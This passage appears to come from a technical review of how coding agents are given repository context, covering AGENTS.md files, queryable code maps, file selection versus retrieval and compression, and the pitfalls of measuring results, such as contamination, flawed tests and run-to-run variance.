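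The agents did follow the instructions in their context files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't, though part of this difference arises because projects that mention uv are also the ones that use it. With a context file, the agents also ran more tests, searched more files and used more project-specific tools. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens when it had a model-written file, which helps explain why its cost rose by a third while its number of steps hardly changed.

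An overview mostly repeats what a few searches would reveal, whereas an instruction can change what an agent does by suggesting something it might not have thought of. The agent reached at least one gold file in all but 3% of runs, so an overview could have prevented few complete failures to find the code. An overview of a few hundred words is also too short to describe much of 3,337 files, and like RepoMaster's 20 module summaries, it usually leaves out the file with the bug.

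The new tasks may have made the code easier to find than usual because their descriptions were detailed, with separate sections for the expected behavior and the specification. The original reports were often vague and sometimes empty. An overview might help more when a report's only detail is that some customers pay too much.

Gloaguen and colleagues studied only bug fixes and new features, so the experiment also has little bearing on using someone else's software, where instructions about which script to run could make a real difference. All the tasks were in Python, which models know well.

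They recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting developers' files to requirements that aren't in the README. That seems right for repairs. For the shop, the file should include "Run `pytest tests/checkout` because the full test suite takes 20 minutes" but not "The `shop` folder contains the shop's code".

### Loading a file or letting the agent open it

If a context file is useful, the agent could still read it only when needed. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three arrangements on tasks from three Python projects:

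- **No file:** the agent had only the code.
- **Always loaded:** the full `AGENTS.md` was in the agent's prompt.
- **Selective:** the project folder contained pages about the repository, and a short note in the prompt told the agent to consult the relevant ones.

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent tried every task three times under each arrangement, for a total of 288 runs. A run succeeded if it passed hidden tests from the developers' own changes.

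| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Always loaded | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Selective | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences amount to one run out of 45 for Claude Code and at most three runs out of 51 for Codex, neither of which is distinguishable from chance.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. Most tasks were also uninformative, because an agent either always passed them or always failed them. In two of the three projects, the selective arrangement used an automatically generated wiki with about 10 and 18 times as many words as the `AGENTS.md`, so the comparison changes both the text and how the agent receives it.

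Khatri examined runs that had failed only one to four tests. In one, the task was to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a request had failed. In another, the agent read the code and found the rule it had to enforce, but connected the check incorrectly. An overview would not have supplied the skill the agent lacked in these two runs.

Khatri reran two of these tasks 36 times in total. The context file never turned a consistent failure into a success. Claude Code passed the login task in two of three attempts without a file, one of three with the file always loaded, and none of three with selective pages. Three attempts per setup are too few to conclude that the text did harm.

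The clearest benefit came from one specific warning. The `AGENTS.md` for opshin, a compiler, mentions that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code's behavior on that project changed accordingly:

| Arrangement | Full test runs per attempt | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 3.67 | 45 minutes |
| Always loaded | 2.44 | 34 minutes |
| Selective | 1.67 | 34 minutes |

Here the selective page had the same content as the always-loaded file, so the comparison is fairer than in the other two projects. It covers only five tasks, though, and Codex showed no such saving. Still, the explanation is straightforward and fits what Gloaguen and colleagues found about instructions.

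An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which Khatri cites, found that `AGENTS.md` files reduced running time and output tokens, while Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. Khatri suggests that the studies disagree partly because one tested Codex and the other tested Claude agents. That can't fully explain the difference, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex with two models and the cost rose with both. A simpler explanation may be that the files contained different instructions, since a warning about slow tests can save time and a request to run more checks can add to it.

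### Maps that an agent can query

An overview has to be written before anyone knows the task. A program can instead prepare a map of the repository for the agent to query. *How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gave five such maps to Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5 at low effort. The syntax map comes from the syntax trees, the call map from the call graph, and the dependency map from the import graph. The documentation map lets the agent search names, signatures and comments, and the hybrid map combines the other four.

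Each map answers a query by first running a BM25 search. All except the documentation map then follow links from the matches and rank the results much as Aider does, with restarts at the matches. Unlike in Aider, the agent chooses when to query the map and what to search for. The answer contains source code, so the agent may not need to open the file.

The researchers compared the maps with ordinary Claude Code on four kinds of task. In the first, the agent read a bug report about the Linux kernel and listed up to ten files that might contain the fault. The others were repairing code, writing a test that reproduces a reported bug, and fixing security flaws. Each range in the table covers the five maps:

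| Task | Number | Success without a map | Success with a map | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding Linux faults | 152 | 71.7% | 75.7–82.9% | −39% to −25% |
| Repairs, SWE-bench Pro | 253 | 49.0% | 44.3–50.6% | −26% to −17% |
| Writing tests, SWT-bench | 161 | 44.7% | 37.9–47.8% | +1% to +12% |
| Security fixes, SecBench | 166 | 28.9% | 25.3–34.3% | −10% to +2% |

For the Linux faults, success means that the faulty file was among the ten listed. The hybrid map did best, finding the file in 17 cases that ordinary Claude Code missed and missing none that ordinary Claude Code found, which is very unlikely to be luck. The other four maps each gained 17 cases too but lost 9 to 11, so their net gains could easily be chance. No map was much better at putting the right file first.

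The maps saved tokens on these tasks by replacing other ways of exploring. Ordinary Claude Code read files about eight times per task, ran six text searches and used ten shell commands. With a map, it made 9 to 13 map queries and did almost nothing else. It still took longer, 82 to 106 seconds compared with 67 without a map.

A call map can lead to code that text search misses. In one case, a user reported that the kernel froze while copying files to a network drive. The fault was two layers below the file system, in the code that sends requests to another computer. The map followed the function calls down to that code and listed the faulty file ninth. Ordinary Claude Code took 42 actions without finding the file.

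The same map failed on a report about a Wi-Fi card that stopped working when the computer went to sleep. The driver loads its firmware without a direct function call, so the map had no link to follow. An ordinary keyword search ranked the right file first. The hybrid map probably did better because it could use whichever kind of link existed.

On SWE-bench Pro, the maps saved tokens and were good at finding code, but they didn't clearly change how many tasks the agent solved. One task required adding an option to a single module of Ansible, a program for managing computers. One query returned the whole module and its test, and the agent finished in 18 turns instead of about 80. But in 124 cases, an agent with a map failed where ordinary Claude Code succeeded. In 100 of those, the agent with the map had found the right files but written the wrong fix.

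Every map increased the number of tokens the agent used to write tests. The agent usually found the right part of the project with or without a map, and then had to work out a test that would fail before the fix and pass after it. The map's output added to the tokens used for that work.

The security results are less clear. With the call map, the agent solved 34.3% of the tasks, compared with 28.9% without a map. A call map suits these tasks because the reports often list the functions that were running when the program crashed. But the agent solved 18 tasks only with the call map and 9 only without it, so the difference could be chance. With every map, more than half the runs used more tokens than they did without one, even where the average fell.

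The study design may also overstate how much the maps help. The researchers instructed the agent to use them, and on repair tasks they blocked it from reading files until it had made one query. Some of the savings may come from that rule. They ran each task only once per map and did not count the tokens used to build the maps. Haiku is also a small model, and a stronger one might have found more of the Linux faults without help.

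### When help with finding code pays off

These results fit a simple estimate. If an overview or map never does harm, the gain in success is roughly

gain = *m* · *r* · *f*

Here *m* is the share of tasks in which the agent would fail to find the code without help, *r* is the share of those failures that the help prevents, and *f* is the share of tasks the agent completes once it has the code.

For the Linux faults, *m* was 28.3% (43 failures). The hybrid map prevented 17 of these failures, so *r* was 40%. The agent only had to name the file, so *f* was 1. The gain was therefore 0.283 × 0.40 × 1, or about 11 percentage points.

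In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, the agents failed to reach any gold file in 3% of runs. If an overview were as good as the hybrid map, and the agent then fixed half the bugs, the gain would be 0.03 × 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.6 percentage points. A perfect overview would add at most 1.5 points at the same fix rate. No experiment of this size could detect a gain that small.

The 3% value for *m* is probably too low, because many fixes involve several files and reaching one doesn't mean finding the others. An agent can also open the right file and fail to recognize the fault. Still, a general overview would be worthwhile only if *m* were much higher.

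A map saves tokens when it replaces searching and reading that the agent would otherwise do, even if the agent would have found the code anyway. That is why the maps reduced token use on SWE-bench Pro without helping the agent solve more tasks. A general overview rarely replaces any reading because it doesn't contain the code to edit.

Even a good documentation map wastes tokens when the search is easy. One Linux bug report gave the name of the faulty file, and ordinary Claude Code found it in a few steps. With the map, the agent kept querying after it had the answer and used nearly 28 times as many tokens.

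For repairs, a sensible default is a short file of instructions that the agent couldn't infer from the code, with text search for everything else. A map that the agent can query is worth adding when the project is large and its bug reports describe symptoms far from their causes, as in the Linux kernel. The agent should try a plain search first when the report contains a file name or an exact error message. A general overview makes more sense for an agent that has to use an unfamiliar repository rather than repair it, but the README may already provide most of what it needs.

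## Measuring whether a context is good

A team that adopts one of these defaults can check whether it helps in its own repository in two ways. It can compare the context with the code that a correct fix required, or it can let the agent attempt the fix and run the tests. The comparison is quicker and takes less compute. The two methods can give different results, and it is easy to make mistakes with either.

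### The measures on one example

In the coupon bug, an order that exactly meets the minimum gets no discount. Suppose people who studied the fix decide an agent should read `applies_to` and `apply` in `promotions.py` and `checkout` in `cart.py`, ten lines in all. A retrieval program instead shows the agent all of `promotions.py` (60 lines, five functions) and `settings.py` (40 lines, three functions).

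Recall is the share of the needed code that the context contains. Precision is the share of the context that is needed. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

| Level | Needed | Shown | In both | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Blocks (here, functions) | 3 | 8 | 2 | 67% | 25% | 0.36 |
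| Lines | 10 | 100 | 8 | 80% | 8% | 0.15 |

The same context looks mediocre when measured by files and very wasteful when measured by lines, so a score means little unless the reader knows which unit it counts. Gold-file recall is simpler because it counts only the files that the accepted fix changed. Here the fix changed only `promotions.py`, which the context includes, so recall is 100%.

Yang and colleagues also measure the share of nonblank lines in the context that are kept verbatim, meaning they match a line of the original file, ignoring trailing spaces. If a compressor altered ten of the 100 lines above, the share would be 90%. The measure doesn't show which lines changed. Altering only the line with the faulty `>` would leave 99% of the lines verbatim, but a patch that quoted the altered line would fail to apply.

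The remaining measures need finished patches. Suppose two methods each attempt ten issues. The full method uses 10,000 context tokens on each issue and resolves five. The trimmed method uses 10,000 tokens on each of the four issues it resolves and 1,000 on each of the six it doesn't.

| Measure | Full | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | 50% | 40% |
| Mean context tokens | 10,000 | 4,600 |
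| Resolution rate per 1,000 mean tokens | 5.0 points | 8.7 points |
| Context tokens per resolved issue | 20,000 | 11,500 |

Dividing the resolution rate by mean tokens makes the trimmed method look far better, although it resolved fewer issues and saved tokens only where it failed. Sam-Bodden rejects that ratio for this reason and reports tokens per resolved issue instead. But tokens per resolved issue equals mean tokens divided by the resolution rate, which is the inverse of the first ratio, so it also favors the trimmed method.

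The extreme case is an empty context. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 resolved 8.7% of the issues without seeing any code, so it used zero context tokens per resolved issue. Either ratio can describe token use, but neither should be used to rank methods. It is safer to report the resolution rate and the mean tokens side by side, and to compare methods at the same token budget.

### ContextBench and the code that agents use

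*ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures recall and precision on 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The researchers took the tasks from four existing benchmarks and preferred those that few agents had solved or whose fixes spanned several files.

For each task, a developer started from the accepted fix and traced the functions, classes and data it depended on, which took about 40 minutes on average. GPT-5 then received only that code and made five attempts at the fix. If at least one patch passed all the tests, the context counted as sufficient, and another developer removed anything redundant. If every patch failed, two more developers repeated the work and the three agreed on a final version, so some gold contexts rest on the developers' agreement instead of a working patch.

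The result is much larger than the fix itself. It averages 460 lines in four files, while the average SWE-bench fix edits 33 lines. These tasks are harder than average, though.

To trace the agents, Li and colleagues recorded the files and line ranges that each one opened. Before submitting a patch, the agent also had to list the code it had used to write it. The recall and precision scores come from this final list. Five agents, all running GPT-5, attempted a subset of 500 tasks:

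| Agent | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 60.9% | 35.2% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 72.6% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 73.3% | 40.0% | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 71.7% | 33.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

mini-SWE-agent is the minimal one, with only ordinary shell commands for searching and reading. It had the best file precision and the best line recall, and Li and colleagues conclude that the other agents may be over-engineered. That is fair for retrieval. But three of the four elaborate agents resolved slightly more issues, and Prometheus, which builds a graph of the repository, resolved the most with the lowest precision. The differences in resolution are small enough to be noise. They still give no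 reason to think that the agent with the tidiest context fixes the most bugs.

The comparison between the code explored and the code used covers four models, all running in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Code opened at each step that it had already seen | Gold code seen but missing from the final list | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
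| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 67.2% | 43.5% | 40.2% |

The two models that dropped the most gold code also resolved the fewest issues. The model writes the list itself, so some of the gap may come from functions it used but didn't list.

In one real failure of this kind, Django ignored a time zone setting for several kinds of database, but OpenHands fixed the bug only for MySQL. It had searched for a function that exists only in the MySQL code. It had also seen the SQLite and Oracle code in a folder listing and had even reproduced the bug in SQLite, so a better overview would hardly have helped.

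### Agent Retrieval Bench and what to read next

In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) call a file relevant if the agent needs to read it next, even if it doesn't resemble the query. Search engines usually judge relevance by that resemblance. In one example from Gin, a web framework, a test fails with a message that names `debug_test.go`, but the agent needs to read `debug.go`, where something is missing.

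The benchmark has 345 such examples of four kinds. The agent has to find the tests for a change, the extra files behind a reviewer's comment, the cause of a failing test, or the other files that an edit affects. A file that the query already hands to the agent doesn't count. The table shows three ways of ranking files:

| Ranking | Gold files in the top 20, all tasks | Gold files in the top 20, failing tests | Gold files at least partly within 8,000 tokens, all tasks |
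|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 70.3% | 79.7% | 37.3% |
| Map in the style of Aider | 63.3% | 83.7% | 37.9% |
| BM25 | 44.5% | 49.3% | 20.5% |

Merging the embedding and map rankings raised the figure for failing tests to 88.0%, so the two find partly different files. The map's results depend heavily on Gin, which supplies 56 of the 101 failing tests. When Qin and Xie gave all 25 repositories equal weight, the map's overall figure fell from 63.3% to 46.2%.

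These scores are for whole files, and most of a file is usually irrelevant. On the three kinds of task with line labels, the median relevant passage was 27 lines long, or 4.7% of its file. The embedding model that found the most gold files ranked only fourth in the line-level scores.

Agents that searched for themselves also often failed to open any gold file. This happened in 35% of the examples with GPT-5.4 mini, 27% with Codex using GPT-5.4 and 29% with Codex using GPT-5.5. These rates are about ten times the 3% that Gloaguen and colleagues found when agents were fixing bugs. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. Qin and Xie's agents only had to choose files and opened between three and seven on average, while an agent fixing a bug keeps looking until something works. How much an overview can help therefore depends a great deal on the task.

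Another 82 examples have no right answer in the repository. In 50 of them, a real report turned out to concern something else, such as a pytest crash caused by a bug in Python 3.13.0. The other 32 pair a report with the wrong repository. The researchers tested a simple rule that returns nothing when the best match scores below a threshold. With this rule, a keyword ranking rejected all 32 wrong repositories but only 34% of the 50 real cases. When the threshold was set without the wrong-repository examples, the rule made all three rankings worse than always returning files. Success with the keyword ranking fell from 49.9% to 29.4%, because the rule also rejected many reports that did have an answer. The match score is therefore a poor sign of whether the repository contains the answer.

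A small pilot with 45 examples has a lesson for anyone designing a test. Codex started with no files, with random irrelevant files, with files from the merged ranking, or with the gold files:

| Starting files | Runs that reached a gold file | Tool calls | F1 of the files chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| Random | 73% | 8.5 | 0.34 |
| Merged ranking | 80% | 5.4 | 0.40 |
| Gold | 100% | 4.2 | 0.63 |

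Starting the agent with random files raised the share of runs that reached a gold file by 22 percentage points, apparently because it made the agent search more. Someone who compared ranked files only with no starting files would have attributed most of that gain to the ranking. Each example was run only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance. The agents also wrote no patches, so the benchmark can't show whether better files lead to more fixes.

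### Why gold files are an imperfect standard

Gold files record what one developer changed on one occasion. Someone could fix the missing discount in `promotions.py`, where the rule is, or in `cart.py`, where the total is. If the developer changed `promotions.py`, an agent that reads only `cart.py` and correctly fixes the bug there gets a file recall of zero.

It is unclear how often this matters. Li and colleagues checked 82 tasks that had more than one passing patch and traced a separate gold context from each patch. On average, the contexts for the same task shared 95% of their combined code. That is reassuring, but the patches were equivalent in meaning, so the result is weak evidence about fixes that take a different approach.

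The more common problem is that the needed code is in files nobody edited. In one ContextBench task, Prometheus had to use a class from the requests library, but it read only two of the class's methods. It hadn't read the constructor, and its patch passed in a kind of input that the constructor doesn't accept, so 26 tests failed. Gold-file recall gives no credit for showing that constructor if the fix doesn't edit it. Precision can also count useful files as errors when they are unlabeled, so Qin and Xie don't use it as a main measure.

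Yang and colleagues found that a context with a higher file score can lead to fewer resolved issues. When GPT-5.6 named the files to change in a single answer, the F1 against the gold files was 0.43. Keeping only files that two answers agreed on raised it to 0.61. Yet the resolution rate was 46.3% with contexts built from the single answers and 43.7% with contexts built from the agreed files. The single-answer lists were longer and used about 50% more tokens, but had slightly better recall. Their F1 was lower because they included extra files, which did no visible harm.

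The resolution rate is also unreliable when the tests are flawed. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had failed and blamed flawed tests for 59.4% of them. Grading by whether the test command exits without an error is even less reliable. Yang and colleagues once graded this way, and an empty patch counted as a success on four of the six issues they checked.

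### Benchmarks that models remember

SWE-bench takes its tasks from popular public projects, so a model may have seen the fix during training. An overview can then look useless in a test even if it would help on private code.

*Cross-Context Verification* cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models correctly named file paths for SWE-bench Verified up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for projects outside the benchmark. Some of the 53% must come from guessing, since issue reports often hint at the location. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a finer test that shows the model the issue a piece at a time, without the repository, and records whether it can already give the file, the logic of the repair or the patch.

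*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect of contamination on published scores. Removing tasks that appeared contaminated cut the resolution rates of the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% in relative terms. On tasks that take a person one to four hours, every system lost more than 20%. Good context ought to matter most on difficult tasks, so memorization is a particular problem there when measuring whether a context is good.

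In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro. But OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Whatever caused the rise, a better context can now add less than 20 points to the best pass rate.

Two checks are easy to run. Giving the model the issue with no code shows how much it can do from memory and guesswork, and splitting the issues by date shows whether results change on newer ones. Yang and colleagues split issues from January 2025 to May 2026 into three periods of 100 issues each. They found no clear change in the gaps between methods, but with so few issues they could have missed a change of ten points.

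### Identical runs with different results

Two runs with identical prompts can produce different results even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each token, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. When Sam-Bodden repeated a temperature-zero run with exactly the same prompts, 6 of 70 outcomes changed, or about 9%. Four issues went from resolved to unresolved and two went the other way.

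Other measurements are similar or worse. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, two models each repeated identical first attempts at temperature zero, and 11.5% of tasks flipped for one model and 12.7% for the other. Yang and colleagues used the providers' default settings, and 8.7% to 18.9% of outcomes flipped when they sampled patches a second time. These flips can cancel out in the totals. With GPT-5.6, their method resolved the same number of issues both times, although at least 26 of the 300 outcomes had changed.

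Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Many published improvements are no bigger than this variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

The way to judge a small lead is to look only at the issues where the two methods had different outcomes. In Sam-Bodden's comparison, the edited code alone led the version with skeletons by two issues. They had the same outcome on 60 of the 70 issues. Of the other ten, the edited code alone did better on six and the version with skeletons on four.

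If the skeletons made no difference, each of those ten issues would be like a coin toss. The chance of six or more heads in ten tosses is

(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.377

and doubling it, because either version could have come out ahead, gives a *p*-value of 0.754. This is McNemar's test. With ten disagreements, the split would have to be at least 9 to 1 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. A lead of two issues can never do so. Even if the methods disagreed on only two issues and one of them won both, the *p*-value would be 0.5.

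Repeating runs reduces this noise, but slowly. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that it takes about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points on the 500 tasks and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Repeated runs also show which tasks have inconsistent results. In *AgentLens* (2026), the same agent attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

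### A test for one repository

A team can test a starting context on its own past changes. The procedure below assumes 40 tasks.

1. Collect recent bug fixes that came with tests, and keep the original reports, including the vague ones. Restore the repository to its state before each fix, and remove the later history so that the agent can't look up the answer.
2. Check every task before using it. The accepted fix must pass the specified tests and an empty patch must fail them. Yang and colleagues lost 12 of 340 candidates this way.
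3. Fix everything except the starting context: the model version, the tools, the instructions, and the limits on tokens and time. Every overview gets the same token budget.
4. Compare the overview with no overview, and also with random files from the repository that take up the same number of tokens. The random files show whether the content of the overview matters or any extra text would do.
5. Run each task five times under each arrangement, mixing the order so that a change in the provider's service affects all of them equally.
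6. Record the tests passed, the total tokens, the time, and the step at which the agent first opened a gold file.
7. Decide before starting what result would justify keeping the overview.

This takes 600 runs. At $4.50 per run, as in the earlier cached example, the input alone would cost $2,700. A cheaper model would cost less, but the result might not apply to the model the team uses.

Dropping tasks that the agent always passes or always fails saves money. A trial run can identify them, but the comparison then needs fresh runs. Otherwise, the agent without an overview will seem to improve even with no change to its context, because the tasks were chosen because it had failed them in the trial. An overview might help the agent solve some of the tasks it always fails, so a few of these should stay.

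The team should average the five runs of each task and subtract the average without the overview from the average with it, which gives 40 differences. Treating the runs as 200 independent results would overstate the evidence, because five attempts at the same bug have a lot in common. Reading the differences one by one is also useful, because a single task can have a large effect on the overall result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a lead of 0.054 in which one task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

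A comparison on 40 tasks can detect only a large effect. If the per-task differences have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the margin of error on their average is about 11 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 190 tasks, and repeating the same 40 would reduce only the variation that comes from chance. The result applies only to the tasks tested. *DeltaSelect* (2026), which presents a method for making such comparisons cheaper, places the same restriction on its scores.

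An effect on token use is easier to establish than an effect on success, because every run yields a token count even when the fix fails. If the effect on success can't be distinguished from noise, as Gloaguen and colleagues found, the overview is worth keeping only if it saves tokens or time.

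## Comparing the methods at equal token budgets

One method can beat another by showing the model more code, so a fair comparison gives each the same number of tokens. Yang and colleagues ran such a test in October 2026 on 300 recent Python issues, each from a different repository. For each issue, a model received the issue report and one context, then wrote one patch. It couldn't open other files or run code, and a patch counted as working if it passed the benchmark's tests. They tested both GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They compared retrieval and compression with their own selector, which shows the model a few whole files.

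### Choosing whole files

The model that will write the patch also chooses the files:

1. A program lists the file paths that share the most words with the issue. The list covers up to half of the repository's paths and at most about 16,000 tokens.
2. The model reads the issue and the paths, but no code, and names the files that must change. It does this twice, independently.
3. The program keeps the files that both answers name, leaving out tests and documentation, and shows them whole. If no file remains, it uses a third answer.
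4. The model reads these files and requests up to four searches, such as one for the callers of a function.
5. The program adds the matching passages, usually whole functions, from up to eight other files.

In the online shop, the model might name `promotions.py` both times from its path alone. After reading the file, it could request the callers of `apply`, which would bring in part of `cart.py`.

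With GPT-5.6, the average context was 13,800 tokens long and held 1.7 whole files plus passages from six others. Claude named more files, so its contexts averaged 27,100 tokens.

For each issue, the other methods had a token budget equal to the size of the selector's context. That size suits the selector, so Yang and colleagues also tested 100 of the issues with budgets of 25%, 50% and 75% of an uncompressed context. None of the compressors or retrievers they tried resolved more than 37% of the issues at any size, while contexts of whole files resolved 41% to 44%.

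### The competing methods

For retrieval, Yang and colleagues ranked chunks with BM25 and with embeddings. They also ranked whole files with BM25, as SWE-bench did.

The compressors start with a longer context and delete what a small model scores as least useful. LLMLingua-2 and LongLLMLingua, both designed for ordinary prose, delete individual tokens. *LongCodeZip* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressor for code that works in larger units. The compressor measures how much each function helps a small model predict the task description, keeps the functions that help most, and then drops the least useful blocks of lines inside them.

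*SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to score each line of code by its relevance to a question, so that a program can delete the low-scoring lines. *SweRank* (Gangi Reddy, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trains models to rank functions by how likely an issue is to require changing them.

SweRank is designed to find the code relevant to an issue report, which ordinary code search does poorly. Queries in a standard code search dataset average 12 tokens and describe what a function does, whereas SWE-bench issues average 460 tokens and describe what went wrong. Gangi Reddy and colleagues collected issues and their fixes from 3,387 Python projects and trained an embedding model to place each issue closer to the functions its fix changed than to similar functions it didn't change. A second model then reorders the best matches.

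On SWE-bench Lite, the smaller SweRank embedding model ranked the right functions in its top ten for 74.5% of issues, compared with 58.8% for a general code embedding model of the same size and 36.9% for BM25. The larger SweRank embedding model reached 82.1%, and reordering its results raised that to 88.7%.

### Results on 300 issues

The first two columns of numbers show the resolution rates. The last three describe the GPT-5.6 runs.

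| Context | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Gold-file recall | Lines verbatim | Patches that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files chosen by the model | 43.7% | 46.7% | 79.0% | 100% | 98.0% |
| SweRank, whole functions | 43.0% | 45.0% | 71.7% | 100% | 97.3% |
| SWE-Pruner | 41.7% | 39.3% | 77.4% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| LongCodeZip | 37.3% | 36.0% | 72.2% | 96.8% | 89.7% |
| LongLLMLingua | 35.0% | 29.0% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 84.0% |
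| LLMLingua-2 | 30.0% | 40.3% | 78.3% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| BM25, whole files | 34.3% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 100% | 95.7% |
| BM25, chunks | 29.0% | 34.0% | 58.3% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Embeddings, chunks | 22.7% | 33.7% | 57.9% | 100% | 78.3% |
| Gold files | 49.3% | 46.3% | 97.0% | 100% | 97.7% |
| No code | 8.7% | 13.0% | 0% | | 42.0% |

The selector led every general compressor and every untrained retriever by at least 6.3 points. Its narrowest leads were both 19 issues. With GPT-5.6, it resolved 30 issues that LongCodeZip missed, while LongCodeZip resolved 11 that the selector missed. With Claude, it resolved 53 issues that LLMLingua-2 missed, while LLMLingua-2 resolved 34 that the selector missed. The lead over LLMLingua-2 could more easily be luck because it comes from more than twice as many disagreements.

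The selector's lead over SweRank is too small to show that it is the better method. With GPT-5.6, the selector resolved 23 issues that SweRank missed, and SweRank resolved 21 that the selector missed. SweRank's training data could include other fixes from the same projects, which may have improved its results.

With Claude, the selector did about as well as the gold files, resolving one more issue. A fix may depend on code in files it doesn't change, and the selector's searches can find some of that code, so the gold files are not an upper limit.

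### When retrieval finds the wrong files

Retrieval favors text that resembles the issue. In one example, a user of the data tool DVC reported a bug by posting a shell script that ran `dvc add` and `dvc diff`. The fix belonged in `dvc/repo/diff.py`. BM25 and embeddings each filled the context with chunks from seven test files, because the tests run similar commands. Ranking whole files with BM25 returned `commands/diff.py`, which has the right name but is in the wrong folder. The selector showed the model the correct file, and the model fixed the bug.

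Yang and colleagues chose that example to illustrate the problem, but the problem is common. For each of the three untrained retrievers, the context included none of the files that needed editing in more than a quarter of the issues, compared with 3.4% for the selector. With embeddings, 32% of the lines in the average context came from test files and only 17% from files that needed editing.

The code needed for a task may also share no words with the task description. Shi and colleagues give the example of writing a function, `train_model`, that takes its settings from a `Config` class. A search for code about training models can easily miss that class. Pan and colleagues say Rivet follows links between files because of this problem.

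SweRank's result shows that retrieval can work when the retriever is trained for the task. Its success is still surprising, because it showed every line that needed changing on only 39% of the GPT-5.6 issues, compared with 70% for the selector. Many of the missing lines were imports, constants and class attributes, which SweRank omits because it ranks only functions and methods. A model can often add an import without seeing the existing ones, which may be why the omissions did little harm.

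### When compression changes the code

Token pruning has the opposite weakness. LLMLingua-2 kept nearly as many gold files as the selector but altered most of their lines. Here is a line from a randomly chosen issue, before and after:

```text
from typing import Any, cast, Dict, Literal, Optional
from typing Any, cast Dict Literal Optional
```

A reader can still tell what the second line means, but a patch that quotes it won't apply. The patches in this experiment were unified diffs, which repeat the lines being replaced and usually a few unchanged lines around them. GPT-5.6 resolved 48 issues with the selector but not with LLMLingua-2, and 28 of those failed with LLMLingua-2 because the patch didn't apply.

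A different edit format didn't solve the problem. On 100 issues, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to give the old text and its replacement instead of a diff. The old text failed to match a unique place in the file on 45 issues with LLMLingua-2, 16 with LongCodeZip, which keeps most lines intact, and 4 with the selector.

Claude did better with LLMLingua-2, and 81% of its patches applied even though only 8% of the lines were verbatim. Yang and colleagues did not establish why. With LongLLMLingua, Claude did not produce a readable patch on 36 of the 300 issues. In 31 of these cases, it returned an empty patch or a placeholder such as "...", apparently imitating the compressed text.

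### Testing the two failures separately

The compressors in the main comparison changed both the choice of files and the text of those files. Yang and colleagues therefore ran two further tests with GPT-5.6 on all 300 issues. In the first, they kept the selector's files and deleted 20% of the tokens in every line. In the second, the compressors started from the selector's candidates (the files named in either of its two answers, plus the search results) and cut these to the usual budget.

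| Context | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Selector | 43.7% |
| Selector, with a second set of patches | 43.7% |
| Selector, with 20% of each line's tokens deleted | 34.0% |
| LongCodeZip, from the selector's candidates | 44.7% |
| LLMLingua-2 deleting whole lines, from the selector's candidates | 40.7% |
| LLMLingua-2 deleting tokens, from the selector's candidates | 36.3% |

Altering the text alone lowered the score by 9.7 points, slightly more than the 9.3 points lost when BM25, rather than the selector, chose the whole files. A smaller version of this test, on 100 issues, was less clear. Altering half the lines lowered the score by 6 points, but altering all of them lowered it by only 3, which only noise would explain.

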